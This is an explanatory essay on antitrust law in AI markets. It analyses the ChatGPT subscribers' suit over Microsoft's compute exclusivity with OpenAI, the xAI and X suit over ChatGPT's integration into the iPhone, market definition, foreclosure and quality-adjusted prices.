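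Microsoft replied in December 2025 with two motions. In one, it argued that the subscribers were dodging the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use, which would send the dispute to a private arbitrator (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). In the other, it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a scheme to hobble OpenAI and push its subscribers towards Copilot "makes no economic sense" (quoted by MLex).

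Whether Microsoft would profit from restricting OpenAI's compute depends largely on how many lost ChatGPT subscribers would switch to Copilot. When ChatGPT loses a subscriber who paid $20 a month, Microsoft loses its 20% share, or $4, plus whatever it earned from renting OpenAI the machines. If Microsoft made $12 a month after costs from each Copilot subscriber, a hypothetical figure, it would come out ahead, before counting the lost rental income, only if more than a third of the people who left ChatGPT chose Copilot. If they spread across the other chatbots in proportion to Bathaee Dunne's market share estimates, Copilot would gain about 26% of them on the July 2025 figures and 36% on the August ones. Once the lost rental income is included, restricting OpenAI's compute looks like a poor bet, though not an absurd one, since a scarce ChatGPT might also let Microsoft charge more for Copilot.

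The plaintiffs argue that Microsoft should have wanted OpenAI to grow, so only a wish to hold it back can explain the restraint. But they overlook that a shortage of computing capacity could also explain it. Microsoft repeatedly told investors in 2024 and 2025 that demand for its AI services exceeded its capacity, and a supplier with too few machines has to limit how much some customers can use.

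Judge P. Casey Pitts heard the motions on 9 April 2026. Microsoft's lawyers called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*), and the judge gave no sign of how he would rule. He later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' alleged facts as true and asks whether they amount to a violation, so the ruling did not determine why prices fell.

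In *Illinois Brick* (1977), the Supreme Court held that only someone who buys directly from the wrongdoer can normally recover federal antitrust damages. Microsoft sold compute to OpenAI, and OpenAI sold subscriptions to the public. The rule does not bar the subscribers' claim if OpenAI was part of the conspiracy, because then they bought directly from a conspirator. But the subscribers mostly describe OpenAI as a victim. OpenAI can be both, since Section 1 does not excuse a party just because it signed reluctantly, but the two descriptions are in tension.

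### The price cut of June 2025

On 10 June 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to add Google's cloud to its suppliers. The same day Altman announced an 80% price cut for o3, then OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens. Bathaee Dunne calls this a natural experiment, an event that changes one cause while everything else stays the same, and concludes that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had been inflating prices for years.

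OpenAI said that day that it had cut the price because improvements to the software that runs the model had made the same model cheaper to serve. Rivals were also cutting prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January at $0.55 per million input tokens, and Google had priced Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10. A developer charging $10 had a reason to cut its price, whoever owned its data centres. The plaintiffs themselves say OpenAI had already lowered some prices in February, four months before the Google news.

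The dates also complicate the link between the Google deal and the 80% price cut. One of Reuters' sources said that the companies had finalised the deal in May, and the report described a plan to add capacity, so it is unclear how many of Google's machines were running ChatGPT on the day of the cut. OpenAI might have cut prices in anticipation. But neither of two earlier events brought a cut of that size: Microsoft loosened the limit on compute in January, and in March OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Also in March, OpenAI added o1-pro, a model that spends extra computation on hard questions, to its API at $150 per million input tokens.

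Prices also fell steeply while the restraint was at its tightest, with Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model, which was about 92% less.

OpenAI is also claimed to have charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors. The 136 figure comes from a YouTube video by the programmer Theo Browne, who divided o1-pro's $150 price by o3-mini's $1.10. But o3-mini is also an OpenAI model. Compared with a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3, o1-pro still cost 50 times as much. The 80% price cut applied to o3, not o1-pro, so the price gap and the price cut involve different products.

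A better test would compare OpenAI with developers whose compute contracts did not change. If those developers cut the price of comparable models by 60% over the same months, OpenAI would have had to lower its price from $10 to $4 to keep pace. It actually lowered it to $2, so the end of the restraint could account for at most $2 of the $8 fall, and better software might account for that as well. But the plaintiffs say the restraint raised prices across the whole market. If so, the rivals' prices were inflated too, and the comparison would understate the harm. Internal records of how many requests OpenAI turned away, and how many Azure machines it asked for and did not get, would probably be better evidence than any price series.

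The subscribers also paid a monthly fee instead of buying tokens. Several were paying $20 a month in 2023 and still were in October 2025, so to prove an overcharge they would have to put a dollar value on the better ChatGPT they did not get. AI prices are also hard to measure in general.

### Supplier or rival

The plaintiffs pleaded a per se violation, alleging that Microsoft and OpenAI compete in consumer chatbots and that the contract restricted the output of one of them. They argue that they would also win under the rule of reason.

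Microsoft was both OpenAI's supplier and its rival, and courts ask which of the two relationships the restraint belongs to. A promise to buy compute from one seller is a term between a customer and a supplier, and it contains no limit on how many ChatGPT subscriptions OpenAI may sell. Microsoft decided on its own how many machines to provide, and Section 1 doesn't cover a supplier acting alone. The promise not to buy compute elsewhere did require OpenAI's consent. The plaintiffs answer that this promise turned Microsoft's own decisions into a cap on a rival, and that a limit on compute is a limit on the product because a model is useless without compute.

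Even if a court accepts the horizontal label, the per se rule does not automatically apply. The closest precedent in the federal appeals court that covers California is *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). AMN, an agency that supplies travelling nurses to hospitals, gave a rival agency, Aya, assignments it could not fill, on condition that Aya would not recruit AMN's staff. The court treated this as a promise between competitors but applied the rule of reason because the promise was ancillary to a real collaboration. Microsoft could likewise argue that exclusivity was ancillary to a collaboration in which it provided OpenAI with billions of dollars and purpose-built supercomputers.

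How much the subscribers must prove depends on how the court classifies the restraint. If it is naked, proving the agreement is enough. If it is horizontal but ancillary, direct evidence of higher prices or lower output may be enough. If it is vertical, under *American Express* they must also define the market and show that a party to the contract has power in it. Microsoft faces a similar argument in a separate suit over computer games, where players say it took payments from Valve, which runs a competing online shop, in return for matching prices. The players call the deal horizontal price fixing, and Microsoft disputes that classification, according to PYMNTS.

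I would expect most judges to put the compute clause in the rule of reason.

 The companies had a real joint project, and the clause is about supply. Exclusive-dealing law then applies.

### Foreclosure and the choice of denominator

An exclusive contract always shuts out some competitors, so courts judge it by how much of the market it closes to them. The leading case is *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new generating station from one supplier for twenty years, but the supplier backed out before the first delivery and argued that the contract was illegal. The Supreme Court defined the market as the whole area from which the power company could practicably buy, a coalfield region with about 700 producers. It upheld the contract, which covered 0.77% of the coal in that market, compared with 18% of the coal sold in Florida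 and Georgia.

*Tampa Electric* concerned a section of the Clayton Act that covers goods, not services such as cloud computing, but courts use much the same approach under the Sherman Act. They identify the product and the area in which sellers compete and buyers can turn for supply, then ask whether the contract forecloses a substantial share of that market. They then consider the strength of the parties, the length of the contract and its likely effects. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), which concerned Microsoft's deals with internet providers to favour its browser, the appeals court noted that a Section 1 plaintiff usually needs to show foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50%, though a monopolist can violate Section 2 with less.

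The share of the market that the contract forecloses depends heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI spends $12 billion a year on Azure. If the market is all cloud services, and these bring in $300 billion, the contract forecloses 4% and the claim fails. If the market is only frontier-grade clusters (tens of thousands of top-end chips wired together) that cloud companies rent to others, and these bring in $30 billion, the share is 40% and the claim remains viable. If the market also includes the clusters that Google and Meta build for their own models, and these are worth another $30 billion, the share is 20%.

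Foreclosure depends on whether the clouds that lost OpenAI's business had enough other customers to survive and keep improving. The narrow market looks right from OpenAI's side, since a developer cannot train a frontier model on ordinary web servers, but it doesn't settle that question. When OpenAI left Google's cloud, Google could rent the same machines to other AI companies or use them itself, and nothing suggests that Google or Amazon ran short of customers. Foreclosure also fits the *Bryant* theory badly, because the subscribers complain that OpenAI grew weaker, not that rival clouds did.

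A plaintiff might go further and argue that Azure alone is the market, because OpenAI had built its models around Microsoft's systems and could not easily move. Courts accept single-supplier markets only under strict conditions. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* describes a recent case in which the judge accepted that customers faced high switching costs but still rejected such a market. Among other things, the plaintiff had to show that customers did not generally know about the restriction when they signed up, which would be hard to prove here because OpenAI negotiated the clause itself.

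Resale exclusivity requires a different foreclosure calculation. The foreclosed parties are the clouds that could not sell OpenAI's models, and the denominator is the supply of comparable models they could sell instead. Google had Gemini, and Amazon sold Anthropic's Claude. If business customers see these as good substitutes, a cloud without GPT models loses little. If many customers insist on GPT, they have to use Azure, and may move the rest of their computing there too. This seems to be the stronger of the two foreclosure arguments, but the plaintiffs in *Bryant*, who are consumers, have not made it.

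### What exclusivity paid for

The efficiency defence is that nobody would have built the machines without exclusivity. In 2019 OpenAI was a small laboratory with hardly any revenue. A supercomputer designed for one customer is worth less to everyone else, so once it is built, the customer can demand a lower price by threatening to leave. An exclusive contract reduces this risk, which economists call the hold-up problem. It also stops another cloud provider from profiting from a model that Microsoft's money helped to train. *Tampa Electric* gives the argument some support, since the Court thought a steady fuel supply was a real benefit to a power company and its customers.

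The defence is stronger for 2019 than for 2024. By 2024 OpenAI had billions in revenue and could have promised to buy a minimum quantity from Azure while staying free to buy more elsewhere. The companies did roughly this in October 2025, with the $250 billion commitment. A plaintiff would call this arrangement a less restrictive alternative. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic without becoming its only cloud provider, and Google invested in Anthropic too. Microsoft can reply that it took the risk earlier, when OpenAI's promise of future purchases would have been worth very little.

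In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff compared the three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic). The agency had used its power to demand documents from all five companies. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained revenue shares, some consultation and control rights, and some exclusivity, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. They worried that such deals could limit other firms' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology and business.

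All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, objecting to passages where the staff went beyond describing the deals to speculate about harm. His objection has some force, because the staff identified ways the partnerships could hurt competition but did not measure whether they had. His dissent mattered more than most partial dissents because he became chairman three days later.

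### Musk's claims

Elon Musk, who helped to launch OpenAI in 2015 and founded a rival AI company in 2023, has also challenged the alliance in court. His main claim was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by taking billions from Microsoft. A federal judge in Oakland sent that claim to a jury in January 2026, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk later lost at trial. In July he won an order that could revive his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubt that the claims will get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial.

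Unlike ChatGPT's subscribers, Musk's company xAI would have gained if Microsoft did limit OpenAI's compute and push up the price of ChatGPT, because xAI could have charged more or picked up frustrated customers. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in *Matsushita* (1986) that competitors cannot recover damages for a conspiracy to raise prices. Musk therefore needs a restraint that shut xAI out of something, and his lawyers have alleged that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its rivals. To judge this claim of capital foreclosure, a court would again have to ask how much of the available money the investors' alleged promises tied up.

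### Bans on training rival models

Developers also restrict their customers. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have had similar clauses. The main target is distillation, in which a company asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models.

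In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which bar customers from using the service to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

The clause is vertical because it binds a customer, so the rule of reason applies. The customers it affects most are actual or potential competitors, but that alone does not make it a cartel. In most circumstances a developer could lawfully refuse to sell to rivals at all, so selling to them for every purpose except one looks milder. The justification is also easy to understand, since fewer companies will pay to train a model if a rival can copy much of its ability for a small fraction of the training cost.

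The objection is that the wording can reach much further than copying. A hospital software company that uses a model's answers to train a small triage tool might count as a competitor if the developer later sells a medical product. A narrower clause against bulk extraction would prevent most of the free-riding, and the developer could also limit suspicious volumes of requests. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program because the licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The court relied on the doctrine of copyright misuse, which does not require an antitrust violation, so the case is mainly a warning to developers and a weaker precedent for suing them under Section 1.

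The foreclosed input here is training data, and the share foreclosed again depends a good deal on how the market is defined. A company that cannot train on GPT's answers can still use human writing, its own data, or the answers of openly released models whose licences permit it, including DeepSeek's R1. Measured against all of these sources, one developer's ban on training with its model's answers forecloses little. The bans could foreclose far more if the market is limited to the output of the very best models and every company that makes one has the same clause. If four developers each supplied a fifth of that output, no single ban would foreclose more than 20%, but together they would foreclose 80%. In *Standard Stations* (1949), the Supreme Court condemned exclusive contracts between an oil company and its petrol stations that covered only 6.7% of sales in the area, partly because the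 company's main competitors used similar contracts. AI developers are not conspiring if each adopts its ban independently, even if they all have the same good reason. If they promised one another to keep the clause, the agreement would be horizontal, and they would have to explain why each needed the others' promise to protect its own model.

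## Market shares and prices: the suit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software in December 2024. The following August, two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X and the chatbot maker xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They alleged that the deal kept rival chatbots, such as xAI's Grok, away from iPhone owners. An agreement between a phone maker and a chatbot maker is vertical, so the plaintiffs have to prove harm under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs usually do this by showing a large market share and a high price, but both can mislead a court in AI markets.

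### What the plaintiffs alleged

When Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, cannot handle a question well, it offers to send the question to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can also draft text in Apple's writing tools and answer questions about what the camera sees. Users don't need an OpenAI account, but the feature works only on recent iPhones. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI, because Apple thought exposure to hundreds of millions of its customers was worth at least as much to OpenAI as a fee. A court therefore has no contract price to examine.

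The plaintiffs put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80%, according to Jurist's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. They argue that the deal protected both positions. In their account, Apple wanted to control how chatbots reached its customers because a chatbot that can pay bills and book taxis makes the phone it runs on matter less. OpenAI, in return, got billions of prompts that no rival could train on. Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) describes this second claim, which depends on a feedback loop in which more prompts improve the model and a better model attracts more prompts. Musk was also angry that Apple's editors had never put Grok on their list of "Must Have" apps.

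The part of the suit about Apple resembles the government's successful 2001 case against Microsoft. Microsoft feared that the Netscape browser would become a platform for other programs and make Windows easy to replace, so it blocked the ways Netscape reached users. Apple, however, put the strongest chatbot on its own phones, which seems inconsistent with trying to hold chatbots back. The part about OpenAI is more coherent, because a leading chatbot gains from being the only one that Siri can consult.

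### Whether the deal was exclusive

Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition* reported that Apple's lawyers called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and said everyone knew Apple planned to add other chatbots. But in *Tampa Electric* the Supreme Court looked at a contract's practical effect, and a contract with no exclusivity clause can still shut rivals out. ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot in Siri when the plaintiffs sued. If Apple simply started with one partner and was slow to add a second, though, the delay was its own decision, which Section 1 does not cover. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that Apple promised exclusivity. Their task became harder in January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Gemini would form the basis of the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind Siri.

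OpenAI's lawyers argued that xAI had shown only speculative harm from an option for "certain features on certain iPhones", PYMNTS reported. How much of the market the deal foreclosed depends again on which prompts we count. Suppose, with invented figures, that Americans send 1,000 chatbot prompts, 600 of them from phones. If 65% of those 600 come from iPhones, that makes 390 prompts, or 39% of the total. But most iPhone owners who use a chatbot open its app, and they can open Grok as easily as ChatGPT. If one iPhone prompt in ten comes through Siri or Apple's other built-in features, the deal covers 39 prompts, or 3.9%. The plaintiffs would answer that Siri receives a huge number of requests that don't reach any chatbot today but will in the future. Most of those requests are for things like a timer or a phone call, though, and it isn't obvious that they would be very useful for training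 a model.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost business because the conduct reduced competition. The Supreme Court held in *Brunswick* (1977) that a company cannot recover for losses that come from more competition, and losing customers to a better or more convenient product is that kind of loss. If iPhone owners like having ChatGPT in Siri, part of xAI's loss comes from a product improvement that benefits them.

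### From the refusal to dismiss to the settlement

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025 and did not explain why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk’s antitrust lawsuit* printed his order, which is a few sentences long. He thought the issues better suited to summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether anything remains for a trial, and warned against reading the order as a view of the merits. The 80% share is therefore still an allegation, and he has endorsed neither the market nor the number.

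The parties then fought over evidence. In February OpenAI moved to compel the plaintiffs to produce documents and other evidence (OpenAI, 2026). In April X complained that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests, and Apple tried to stop X from questioning its chief executive, Tim Cook, under oath. In May the judge refused to make Cook a custodian (someone whose files a party must search) but allowed X to name Apple's head of software as one, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

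Apple sued OpenAI, its alleged partner, in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). On 14 September X and xAI, both now owned by Musk's company SpaceX, permanently dropped their claims against Apple. Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the filing gave no terms and that Pittman left the claims against OpenAI in place.

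OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the rest of the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. For instance, if Apple had promised Grok a place on the iPhone, it would be hard to keep claiming that the iPhone was closed to Grok. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

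OpenAI had money at stake as well. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole loss, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries* (1981) that a member who pays cannot make the others contribute. Courts also triple the loss before they subtract what other defendants have paid. If xAI proved a loss of $1 billion and Apple had settled for $200 million, OpenAI would owe $2.8 billion.

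### Drawing the market

An 80% share means little until someone decides what it is 80% of. Economists usually start with a small group of products and ask whether a single company selling all of them would profit from raising the price by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the group is too small, and economists add the products those customers would switch to.

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the seller spends $8 of that serving the customer. With 100 subscribers, the seller makes $12 on each, or $1,200 in total. If it raises the price to $21, it makes $13 on each and needs about 92 subscribers to earn the same, so the increase is profitable if it loses fewer than 7.7% of them. In general, the break-even loss is the price increase divided by the sum of the price increase and the profit margin, both as shares of the original price, here 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60).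 If serving a customer cost only $2, the margin would be 90% and the break-even loss 5.3%. If more than the break-even share of subscribers would switch to a free chatbot or a search engine, paid chatbots alone are not a market.

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so a 5% price increase would leave their price at zero. The 2023 merger guidelines of the Justice Department and the FTC deal with this by allowing the imaginary monopolist to worsen other terms, such as quality or service. The idea is sound, but it is hard to say what makes a chatbot 5% worse. A cut from 100 free messages a day to 95 is easy to measure, but a slight drop in factual accuracy is not.

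Courts can instead look at what people do when a product is unavailable. The FTC lost its monopoly case against Meta in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg considered an experiment in which Meta's economist paid people to spend less time on Facebook and Instagram, as well as periods when one of the large apps was unavailable. Much of the time moved to or from TikTok and YouTube, so Boasberg counted them as rivals, which made Meta's share too small for a monopoly. Chatbots have outages often enough for a similar test. ChatGPT had one lasting many hours on 10 June 2025, and the logs of Google, Anthropic and xAI would show how many extra requests they received. A short outage understates substitution because some people just wait, but it would still be better evidence than a lawyer's list of similar products.

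OpenAI's market share in the iPhone suit depends heavily on which products count as chatbots. Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries in its search results reached two billion people a month. Many of those people were asking questions they could have put to ChatGPT. If the summaries count as a chatbot, OpenAI's share falls far below 80%.

### One industry, several leaders

Even when the parties agree on the market, which company leads it depends on the measure. The table uses the companies' own statements and press reports from October 2025, two months after the suit began. The last row comes from a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

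| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 800 million a week | 650 million a month | Not published |
| Annualized revenue from AI models | About $13 billion | Not reported separately | About $7 billion |
| Tokens processed for API customers | 6 billion a minute | 7 billion a minute | Not published |
| Share of large companies' API use | 25% | 20% | 32% |

OpenAI leads by users and revenue, Google by tokens, and Anthropic among large companies. The first row also compares weekly with monthly users, and Google's figure includes anyone who opens Gemini once a month. Meta announced in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users, which would put it ahead of Google, but it had placed the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, where people can use it almost by accident.

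Token counts are no more reliable. That October, Google also said it processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. The seven billion tokens a minute from API customers come to about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of that total. Most of the rest came from Google's own products, where many users never chose to use a language model. Token counts also favor wordy models. A model that uses 30,000 tokens to work through a problem scores fifteen times as high as one that solves it in 2,000.

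Revenue looks like the most solid measure, but it depends on accounting. In April 2026 Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. That seemed to put it ahead of OpenAI, which had recently reported about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. An internal OpenAI memo obtained by journalists argued that Anthropic's figure was about $8 billion too high because it included money that went to the cloud companies reselling its models. By that count Anthropic had about $22 billion and was still second.

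### Shares that move

The estimates also change quickly. Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of large companies' use at 50% at the end of 2023 and half that eighteen months later. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Gemini went from about 6% to 21%. In September 2025, weeks after xAI had told a court that it could not compete fairly, one of its coding models led the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach hundreds of models through one account. The lead was partly the result of a promotion, since several tools were offering the model free, but it still showed how fast a seller can gain tokens.

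Courts usually infer monopoly power from a very high market share. In the *Alcoa* case (1945), Judge Learned Hand thought 90% was enough, 60% or so doubtful and 33% certainly too little. The inference holds only if the share lasts. In *Syufy* (1990), a cinema owner had bought out his main competitors in Las Vegas and for a while showed nearly every new film in the city. A small local rival then expanded and took a good part of the business, and the appeals court found that the owner had no power to keep others out.

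Microsoft made the same argument in its 2001 appeal, saying that software changed too fast for shares to prove anything and that the government should have to show monopoly power directly. The court rejected this because Microsoft had more than 95% of the market and a durable barrier protected it. People bought Windows for the programs written for it, and programmers wrote for Windows because people had bought it. So a judge should ask how many customers a company has now and what would stop them from leaving next year. The best candidate for such a barrier around OpenAI is ChatGPT's memory of users' past conversations, which a new chatbot lacks. The billions of prompts are a weaker candidate, since Google took so much of ChatGPT's traffic within a year.

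### Customers who use several models

A market share assumes that each customer chooses one seller, or at least that the choices add up to 100%. Suppose 100 companies buy AI models. Eighty use OpenAI's, 50 use Google's and 30 use Anthropic's, so there are 160 customer relationships. OpenAI has 80% of the companies but half of the relationships, and a judge could honestly report either number. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. If one model's price rises, companies that send each task to the model best suited to it can move work to another model in an afternoon, without closing an account.

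Consumers seem to behave differently. The same firm estimated late in 2025 that fewer than one in ten ChatGPT users also visited another leading chatbot. Most people will not compare several assistants for an everyday task. That helps the plaintiffs in the iPhone case, because a built-in assistant has the most influence over people who never look for an alternative. It also means that the consumer and API markets need separate figures, even though the same model serves both.

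### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba with Qwen and DeepSeek with R1, publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Market shares based on revenue, API tokens or chatbot users do not count a hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines, even though OpenAI may have lost that hospital as a customer. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a programmer may download a model twenty times and never use it. On OpenRouter, where use is visible, open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025.

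Open-weight models also make entry quicker. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to one, so a developer that raises the price of an ordinary model may face dozens of new sellers within weeks, none of whom had to pay for the training. However, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That gap doesn't matter to a customer who needs a meeting summarized, but for one who needs the best available coding agent, an open model may not be a good substitute until a few months later. A market limited to frontier models is therefore plausible, but the models in it change several times a year, so they would change before a trial ended.

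### Prices that fall whatever happens

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of about 280. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

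A defendant will present such numbers as proof of competition, but they are weak proof because costs were also falling. Suppose a developer spends $5 to serve a million tokens and sells them for $6. Two years later, better chips and software have cut the cost to 50 cents, and competition would bring the price to about 60 cents, but the developer charges $1.80. Its price has fallen by 70%, yet its customers pay three times the competitive price. A plaintiff who relies on a price cut, as the ChatGPT subscribers did with OpenAI's 80% cut, has the opposite problem, because the price might have fallen anyway. Both sides need an estimate of the competitive price, which the trend alone doesn't provide.

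The price of completing a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and answers in 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents a question. A newer model might charge $2 but use 30,000 tokens because it reasons at length before answering, so the question costs 6 cents even though the token price is 80% lower. The newer answer may well be worth the difference, but whether the customer is better off depends on the quality of the two answers, which can't be learned from a price list.

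### Free users and advertisers

Free users complicate this further, because a seller that cannot charge them can still show them more advertisements or allow them fewer messages. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so it now serves both users and advertisers, whose interests partly conflict. Under *American Express*, a plaintiff suing over such a platform might have to prove harm to the two groups taken together.

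The rule in Ohio v. American Express, that courts must consider both sides of a platform together, probably doesn't apply to chatbot advertising. The majority limited the rule to platforms where both sides join in a single transaction, and it gave newspapers as a contrast. Advertisers want many readers, but readers mostly don't care how many advertisers there are, so a court can look at the market for advertisements alone. A chatbot that shows advertisements resembles the newspaper. A chatbot that buys a pair of shoes for the user and charges the shop a commission is closer to the card network, and OpenAI started letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers in this way in September 2025. Higher commissions alone would not show harm in that case, because OpenAI could say that they paid for a better free service. One app may need different treatment for different features, and the parties may have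 to argue over this before a court reaches the merits.

### A fixed price and a worse deal

When a product's quality changes, economists use a quality-adjusted price, which is the price divided by some measure of what the buyer gets. American statisticians have long done this for computers, whose sticker prices are a poor measure of the cost of computing. Suppose a chatbot's price stays at $20 a month, and its quality is measured by the number of tasks it completes correctly for a typical subscriber in a month, which starts at 100. With full competition, developers would improve its quality by 40% a year. An agreement that weakens competition reduces this to 15%.

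| | Today | After two years, full competition | After two years, weakened competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Tasks completed | 100 | 196 | 132 |
| Price per task | 20.0 cents | 10.2 cents | 15.1 cents |

An ordinary price study finds no harm because the subscription price stays the same and the price per task falls even under the restraint. Yet subscribers pay nearly 50% more per task than they would with full competition. At the competitive rate of 10.2 cents, 132 tasks would cost about $13.50, so each subscriber overpays by about $6.50 a month. For ten million subscribers, that is $65 million a month before a court triples the damages.

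The inputs to this calculation are hard to defend. Someone has to establish that quality would have grown by 40% without the agreement, which nobody can observe. An economist could compare the company with rivals outside the deal or with its own record before it, but neither comparison works if the whole industry slowed down at once. The example also assumes that every extra task is worth as much as the first. A subscriber who never has more than 140 tasks a month loses 8 of them to the restraint instead of 64, so at the same rate the loss is under a dollar.

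Benchmarks, the usual measure of quality, are awkward evidence for a jury. Scores level off as models approach 100%, and developers may train on the questions. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes only a twelfth of them, and which improvement is larger depends on whether the customer can tolerate mistakes. The injury can still be real even if it is hard to measure. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, users who have sued four developers over a supposed deal to "pace the frontier" complain of slower improvement itself.

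### Other ways to show harm

The simplest substitute for a price test is to look for a drop in quality that customers would notice and that no change in cost explains. Tighter message limits, slower answers and weaker privacy are good signs to look for because people can count or compare them. This test works best when the change comes suddenly after an agreement begins. It helps little in the iPhone suit, because the deal made the iPhone better and the plaintiffs complain about what Grok might have become.

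Under another approach, a court would examine rivalry in research. It would ask how many companies have the chips, staff and money to build the next generation of models, and whether the agreement reduces their reasons to try. This rivalry is visible in how developers react to one another. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, Sam Altman declared a "code red", postponed other projects, and released GPT-5.2 within days. If developers stopped reacting like that, it would be a worrying sign, but not a conclusive one, because economists disagree about how much rivalry is best for research. For example, a company that expects rivals to copy its work at once has less reason to pay for it.

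The appeals court that covers Texas accepted a market of this sort in *Illumina v. FTC* (2023). Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, the developer of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines, but most of them had nothing on sale yet. The market included research and development, and the court found good evidence that Illumina could hinder those competitors and would profit from doing so. It sent the case back on another point, and Illumina gave up Grail. Merger law requires only that harm be likely, however, while a plaintiff under Section 1 must show that it happened.

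*Illumina* also shows how to test control over a scarce input. A court asks whether rivals need the input, whether they can get it elsewhere, and whether its owner gains by withholding it. The case for control on the first two points is strong for advanced chips but weak for Siri's prompts. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without those prompts, and Musk called it the smartest AI in the world. xAI could also train on the posts of X, its fellow plaintiff, which no other developer owned.

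The most promising substitute is direct evidence that a deal excluded someone, some of which comes from documents. If another developer asked for a place in Siri and an Apple manager replied that the contract with OpenAI forbade it, market shares would hardly matter in deciding whether the deal was exclusive. This is why the parties fought over whose files to search.

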